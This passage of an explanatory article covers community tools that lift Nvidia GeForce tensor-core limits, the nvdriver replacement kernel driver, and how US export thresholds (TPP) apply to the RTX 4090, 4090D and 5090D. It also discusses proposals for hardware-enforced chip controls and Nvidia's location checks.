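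Zagitta has the better argument. GeForce tensor cores already run at the full rate with FP16 accumulation, and SageAttention users have relied on that mode since 2024. Workstation cards with the same chips also run FP32 accumulation at the full rate.

The comparison with workstation cards isn't perfect, however. The RTX 6000 Ada's power limit works out to 0.53 watts per tensor core, compared with 0.88 for the RTX 4090, so the gaming card's chip can get much hotter than the workstation card's if the cooling is poor. The limit also covers the whole card, so it doesn't directly control how much of the heat comes from the tensor cores.

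WinFuture reports that tests found no change in power use, but it gives no wattages. That can't be true of every program. In the 4090's peak-rate test, the tensor cores did twice as much work at the same clock speed, so the card almost certainly drew more power. The claim probably applies to programs that had already pushed the card to its power limit. For those programs, the unlock reduces the electricity used per task. An RTX 3090 Ti that generates 58.6% more images per hour at the same power uses 37% less electricity per image.

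Neither TechSpot nor WinFuture mentions any cards damaged by the tools. But both articles appeared within about ten days of the first known test, and heat can take months or years to wear out a chip. The cards most likely to be damaged are those already in poor condition, such as cards with dried-out thermal paste or memory that someone replaced by hand. nlzy's test card had its memory replaced this way, which may partly explain the stronger warning.

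### Nvidia's response

Nvidia doesn't appear to have commented on the tools, and there is no public report of a later driver that blocks them. Nvidia might not list such a change in its release notes, since it didn't mention removing the mining limit in 2022. But Zagitta was still adding users' results to the project page in the weeks before 1 December, which suggests that the unlock still worked for many people.

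Nvidia's GeForce driver licence has for years prohibited reverse engineering and modification. Users of gpu-unlock keep the original driver, so they can argue that they aren't breaking this rule. The developers may be in a weaker position if they had to reverse-engineer Nvidia's code to find the method. At the end of 2017 Nvidia also banned using GeForce drivers in data centres, except for blockchain work. The ban matters little to hobbyists, but a large company that filled a data centre with unlocked gaming cards would take a legal risk.

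Nvidia could try to restore the half-speed setting through a new driver or firmware, but owners could stay on an old driver, as miners did in 2022. New cards would be easier to protect. WinFuture's *Nur Resterampe für Gamer* (2026) reported on 3 November that shops were due to sell the RTX 3060 again, because the memory for newer cards was going to AI data centres. The tools also unlock the 3060. Nvidia changed newly made 3060s in May 2021 to protect the mining limit, and it could do something similar again.

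Nvidia may not think the effort worthwhile. Memory is so scarce that the company can't meet the demand for new cards, so it probably loses few sales when hobbyists get more out of old ones. Large firms that buy workstation cards also want certified software and support, and a free tool by an anonymous developer offers neither.

### Will companies buy up used cards?

WinFuture fears that firms will buy up used GeForce cards for AI data centres, which would raise prices and leave gamers with even less choice. The RTX 3090 and 4090 are the obvious targets because they have 24 GB of memory.

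The fear has some basis. The price of used CMP 170HX cards rose at least fivefold after their unlock in June 2026. In *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke*, Hintze repeats a September allegation that Chinese AI companies were hoarding RTX 5090s despite the US embargo. The card launched in Germany at €2,329, but by September no shop there had it for less than €5,000. Companies would also benefit more from the unlock than most individuals, because they can serve many users at once, and with enough users even token generation depends on arithmetic speed.

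But the CMP 170HX was almost useless for AI before its unlock, which also gave it far more usable memory. The RTX 3090 was already popular with AI users, and the new tools don't add memory. An unlocked RTX 4090 still has half the memory of an RTX 6000 Ada and gained little in the one independent matrix test, so a company has little reason to pay much more for it than before.

Prices were already rising before the unlock:

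- In August, modified RTX 3080s with 20 GB of memory cost the equivalent of €380 to €400 on China's used market, according to Westphal (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3080 mit 20 GByte VRAM liegt plötzlich im Trend*. Mining farms and later AI users had bought such cards, and now gamers were buying them because new ones were too expensive or sold out.
- Murtaza (2026), in *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*, reported in September on six weeks of price tracking. The RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX had each risen by 27%.
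- Peachey (2026), in *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think*, told owners the same month that their old cards could be a goldmine because of the memory shortage.
- At the start of November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen by 35% in three months. The unlock had been public for only about two weeks of that time.

Since the memory shortage affects all kinds of cards, a higher price for a used RTX 3090 in November wouldn't prove that the unlock had caused it. AMD's RX 7900 XTX would make a useful comparison because it also has 24 GB, but the unlock can't make it faster. If used 3090 and 4090 prices had risen much faster than 7900 XTX prices since late October, WinFuture's prediction would look right. No reliable before-and-after prices for the used Nvidia cards appear to be available, so the effect of the unlock is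 unknown, but the memory shortage probably explains most of the increase.

### nvdriver

At the end of November another project set out to remove a longer list of Nvidia's restrictions. Eric Hartford, a developer known for the Dolphin language models, released nvdriver, a free replacement for the part of Nvidia's Linux driver that runs in the kernel. Hartford used AI to help reverse engineer Nvidia's driver, according to *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026). He started the project because of a Tesla V100, an older data-centre card that Nvidia's own open-source kernel module doesn't support.

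nvdriver is meant to allow direct transfers between GeForce cards, remove the cap on how many videos a card can encode at once and skip the licence checks for sharing one card among several virtual computers. InsiderLLM notes that most of these changes come from earlier community projects, which Hartford credits. The half-rate limit isn't on the published list, so nvdriver doesn't replace the October tools.

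News reports also differ on what it does for mining cards. WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026) lists full computing power for the CMP series among the project's aims. InsiderLLM, whose writer read the code, found only a list of cards the driver will accept, and being accepted doesn't make a card's arithmetic faster.

Hartford's speed figures come from a server with eight V100s. Memory bandwidth rose from about 822 to 1,041 gigabytes per second, and prompt processing became 12% to 13% faster, because nvdriver raises the memory clock by 26%, from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz. At the standard clock, memory bandwidth is about the same as with Nvidia's driver. Nvidia uses the higher clock in the V100S, a later model with the same chip, but an ordinary V100 isn't rated for it.

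The overclock is on by default and applies to every V100 in the computer. nvdriver lowers the clock only after the card reports a fault, by which time the user's job has already failed. Even with the faster memory, token generation was 3.5% slower than with Nvidia's driver. Token generation depends mainly on memory speed, so nvdriver probably loses time somewhere else.

Nvidia's driver supports far more cards than testers have tried with nvdriver. The project lists GPU generations from Maxwell (2014) to the current Rubin, but its developers had checked most of them only in software that imitates a processor. InsiderLLM collected the results on real cards from 30 November and 1 December:

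| Card or chip | Result with nvdriver |
|---|---|
| Tesla V100, server module | Works, tested mostly on one server |
| Tesla V100, plug-in card | Works at the standard memory clock, but hangs or gives invalid results at the raised one |
| RTX 3090 | Runs AI software on one contributor's computer, which froze during some direct transfers |
| RTX 3080 Laptop | Driver loads, but the card's processing units never start |
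| AD107 (RTX 40 series) and TU117 (Turing) | The GPU can't start its firmware |
| Tesla P100 | Starts only partly |
| CMP 90HX | Start-up fails |

The list was soon out of date. SecurityDog reported that by 3 December the project page named three tested cards from the Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, including the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4060. The 4060 uses the AD107 chip, which had failed to start two days earlier.

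On 6 December, Borja (2026) reported in *Windows is getting the open-source Nvidia GPU driver* that developers were adapting nvdriver to Windows for desktop use and games. They have a lot of work ahead, since as of 2 December nobody had confirmed that the Linux version worked with a monitor attached. nvdriver users also still depend on Nvidia, because it needs the company's firmware and the rest of its driver package, in one particular version.

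## 2023 to 2026: export rules and limits enforced inside chips

The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China and some other countries, mainly based on how fast the chips can calculate. The October 2026 tools doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate for a common kind of AI arithmetic, but an unlocked card almost certainly falls under the same rules as an ordinary one, because the official score is based on a mode that Nvidia never slowed down. The unlock matters more for cards that meet the export limit only because a setting or program limits their speed, and for proposals to enforce AI rules inside chips.

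### How the rule scores a chip

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, introduced the current thresholds in October 2023. They use a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter sums this score across all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. In the rule, this operation is D = A × B + C, which tensor cores also perform. A multiply-add counts as two operations, as in TFLOPS figures, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed that the maker advertises.

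The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. The size of the running total doesn't matter, so an FP16 multiplication counts as 16 bits whether the chip accumulates in FP16 or FP32. Multiplying by the bit length also makes number formats comparable, so a chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The exporter must use the "maximum value theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer has published. Speeds that depend on a model having zeros in a regular pattern don't count.

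The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. Gaming chips below it are exempt. Chips designed or marketed for data centres can need a licence at a TPP of 1,600 or more, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

### The RTX 4090's score

The scores in this section are calculations from published speeds, not official rulings. For the RTX 4090, Nvidia lists 330.3 TFLOPS with FP16 accumulation, which gives

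330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

This is about 10% above the threshold. With FP32 accumulation, the half-rate limit would bring the score down to

165.2 × 16 ≈ 2,643

But the rule uses the highest score, so the 4090 scores 5,285 with or without the unlock. This holds however officials treat the accumulation modes, because the card also processes 8-bit whole numbers at the full rate of about 660.6 trillion operations per second, and 660.6 × 8 is also 5,285. The unlock also doubles TF32 speed, from 82.6 to 165.2 TFLOPS, but this can't raise the score above 5,285 even if each TF32 number counts as 32 bits.

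| Card | Highest 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | TPP from FP32 accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 113.8 | 1,821 | 910 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 160 | 2,560 | 1,280 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 2,643 |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 6,704 | 3,352 |

Among the three unlockable cards, the choice of mode could have mattered only for the 4090, because the RTX 20 and 30 cards in the table stay far below 4,800 in every mode. If the rule had counted only FP32 accumulation, the 4090 would have been exempt when Nvidia sold it, and its owner could then have used a free program to take it past the threshold.

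### The formula since 2023

The bureau has changed its export rules several times since 2023, but the formula seems not to have changed. In February 2025 the bureau repeated the same definition and thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), still refers to that definition.

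The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had stopped enforcing that May. The TPP formula is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and doesn't depend on it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, doesn't list a new formula among the changes, and the new rule uses TPP to set a new limit. The RTX 4090's score is therefore probably still 5,285.

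The new limit concerns data centres that rent out computing power. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to another law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody was allowed to ship to it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presented the new rule as a way to stop this.

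Suppliers now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network can count as one. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips would reach the threshold, or 2,271 RTX 4090s. It would take 4,540 RTX 4090s if the half-rate score counted, but the official score already assumes the full rate, so the unlock doesn't change the number here either.

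### Gaming cards made for China

Nvidia responded to the 2023 threshold with the RTX 4090D, a slower version of the 4090 for China. The 2023 rule created a licence exception that could cover gaming chips above the threshold, but a card below it did not need the exception. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* therefore slightly overstates the restriction when it says the ordinary 4090 was too powerful to export to China legally.

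The 4090D has fewer working cores. Tom's Hardware puts the reduction at 12.8%, but Nvidia's core counts, 14,592 against 16,384, make it 10.9%. That leaves 456 tensor cores. At the 4090's boost clock of 2.52 GHz, they reach

456 × 128 × 2 × 2.52 billion ≈ 294 trillion

operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,707. The card is only 2% below the threshold, so a clock of 2.57 GHz would take it past 300 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware notes that owners could raise the 4090D's power limit to 600 watts and overclock it to win back the lost speed. The official score ignores this because it relies on the speed that Nvidia states.

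The exemption for gaming chips matters a lot to the 4090D, whose chip area of about 609 square millimetres gives it a performance density of about 7.7. A data-centre chip with that density would need a licence at any score of 1,600 or more.

If the RTX 40 unlock works on the 4090D, its peak rate with FP32 accumulation would rise from about 147 to 294 TFLOPS. Owners in China could then train models faster on a card that Nvidia had exported legally. But the bureau already counted such a card at its full 294 TFLOPS when it set the threshold, so the threshold never relied on the half-rate limit.

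The RTX 5090D is a more interesting case because Nvidia didn't remove any cores. It has the same core counts and clock speeds as the RTX 5090, but its advertised AI speed is 29% lower, at 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352. These are figures for 4-bit numbers, and they include the doubling for models with regular zeros. Without that doubling, the 5090D reaches about 1,188 trillion operations per second, so its score is

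1,188 × 4 ≈ 4,750

or 1% below the threshold. Such a close fit suggests that Nvidia chose the speed to meet the rule.

The half-rate limit couldn't have kept the RTX 5090D below 4,800. The RTX 5090 has that limit and still scores 6,704, because FP16 accumulation and the 8-bit and 4-bit modes run at full speed. Nvidia therefore had to slow all of these modes on the 5090D, cutting 16-bit arithmetic to less than 300 TFLOPS.

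How Nvidia slows the card is much less certain. Shortly before the card's release, Tom's Hardware reported that a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell had found a lock in the driver or firmware. When the card detected AI inference or cryptocurrency mining, it supposedly locked itself after three seconds. The user also said that owners couldn't overclock the card or combine several for one task.

The lower AI speed is well supported because it is in the card's specifications. The only source for the three-second lock is one anonymous forum user, and part of the story is hard to believe because generative AI was apparently unaffected, even though running a generative model is a form of inference. A lock that starts after three seconds would also be an odd way to meet the rule, since the card would run at its full theoretical speed until then. A constant limit on how often the chip issues certain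 instructions, like the one on ordinary GeForce cards, would fit the specifications better, but there is no public evidence for that either.

The rule is also ambiguous about the 5090D. If the "maximum value theoretically possible" means what the circuits could do without any limit, the card should score 6,704, the same as an RTX 5090. If it means the highest speed Nvidia claims, the card scores 4,750. Nvidia's design makes sense only on the second reading. The difference didn't matter for the 4090, because Nvidia's own documents listed the full speed. It would matter if someone lifted the 5090D's limit, because the card would then reach a speed the rule was meant to keep out of China. The October tools don't work on the RTX 50 series, and nobody is known to have lifted the 5090D's limit.

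The January 2026 rule handles this risk better, though it covers larger chips. It lets the bureau consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200, and requires an independent US laboratory to confirm the figures on a sample from each shipment. A laboratory could confirm a limited speed without learning whether software can lift the limit. But the rule also requires that the chip was on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and that shipments to China and Macau don't exceed half of those to US customers. A version made only for China and slowed by a setting couldn't meet those conditions.

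### Proposals to enforce rules inside chips

Researchers have proposed building export rules and other AI rules into the chips themselves. Customs officers can check a shipment once, but they can't see where a chip goes afterwards or what its owner does with it.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed enforcing such rules through secure mechanisms on high-end AI chips. They argued that many chips already contain much of the necessary technology, but that it would need strengthening before governments could rely on it against determined attackers.

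Offline licensing is one of the best-developed ideas. A chip would work at full speed only for a fixed time or amount of computing, after which its owner would need a new licence from a regulator. The licence would be a digitally signed message for that particular chip. The chip would check the signature itself, so it wouldn't need a permanent internet connection. If a smuggler took the chip to a banned country, the regulator could refuse to renew the licence.

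Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence check that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip would need to reject firmware without the maker's signature, or the owner could install a version that skips the check. It would also need to reject older firmware, even if signed, in case it had a flaw. And it would need protected memory, so that the owner couldn't reset the count of computing left on the licence.

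In 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a signed driver that lifted the RTX 3060's Lite Hash Rate mining limit, and the card had no way to block it. To prevent this, a chip must be able to reject software even when its signature is valid.

Petrie accepts that someone with physical access to a chip could still attack the hardware. The proposal relies on such attacks being expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A software attack is more dangerous because once one person finds it, others can copy it at almost no cost.

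*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, examines another proposal, a "fixed set" design in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. A buyer could use each group for ordinary work but couldn't combine many groups into a supercomputer for training the largest models.

### Nvidia's location checks

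Location checks are the first of these ideas to reach a large number of customers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets operators prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It had been largely optional before the announcement, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

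Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The delay in a chip's reply can reveal its location because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A trusted server in Singapore could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Although an operator can add delay, they can't reduce it below this minimum. The check fails if someone copies the key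 out of the chip, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for it.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for audits and mentions no function that slows down or disables a chip in the wrong place. Nvidia also still checks customers' sites after delivery. The requirement is therefore more like an inspection system than the half-rate limit, and it doesn't apply to people with a GeForce card at home.

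### Does the GeForce unlock count against such schemes?

It is unclear whether any specialist in chip security has publicly compared the GeForce unlock with these schemes. Tom's Hardware had earlier compared the 5090D's limits with Lite Hash Rate, which failed, and wrote that only time would tell whether the 5090D's limits would work.

The case for the comparison is that volunteers changed a speed setting on cards that Nvidia had already sold and couldn't take back. A government that relied on a similar setting could lose control of a whole generation of exported chips just as suddenly. A company or state that needs AI chips can also spend far more on an attack than a few hobbyists can.

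But the half-rate limit was easier to remove than the limits Petrie and others propose would be. The chip apparently accepts the new setting from software that Nvidia didn't sign, and GeForce owners never have to prove that their card still has the limit. Under a licensing or location scheme, a data-centre operator would have to keep sending valid proofs, and failing to do so would be a reason for an inspection. Nvidia also may not have tried very hard to protect the half-rate limit, since its removal costs the company little.

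The comparison is a fair warning about limits like the one on the RTX 5090D, where a chip capable of full speed is held back. It is much less relevant to location checks, because changing a speed setting doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Offline licensing is somewhere in between. The licence needs a signature, but the chip still has to slow itself down when the licence runs out, and an attacker could try to disable that step.

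The unlocking of the CMP 170HX mining card in June 2026 is stronger evidence against such schemes than the GeForce tools. The card's fuses and security firmware are much closer to the designs researchers recommend, yet one flaw in the firmware defeated them. Newer data-centre chips reportedly rely on the same kind of firmware but don't necessarily have this flaw, and Nvidia can send firmware updates to operators who want its support. But smugglers have good reason to refuse an update that would restore a limit, so such a scheme would have to make chips stop working unless they were updated.
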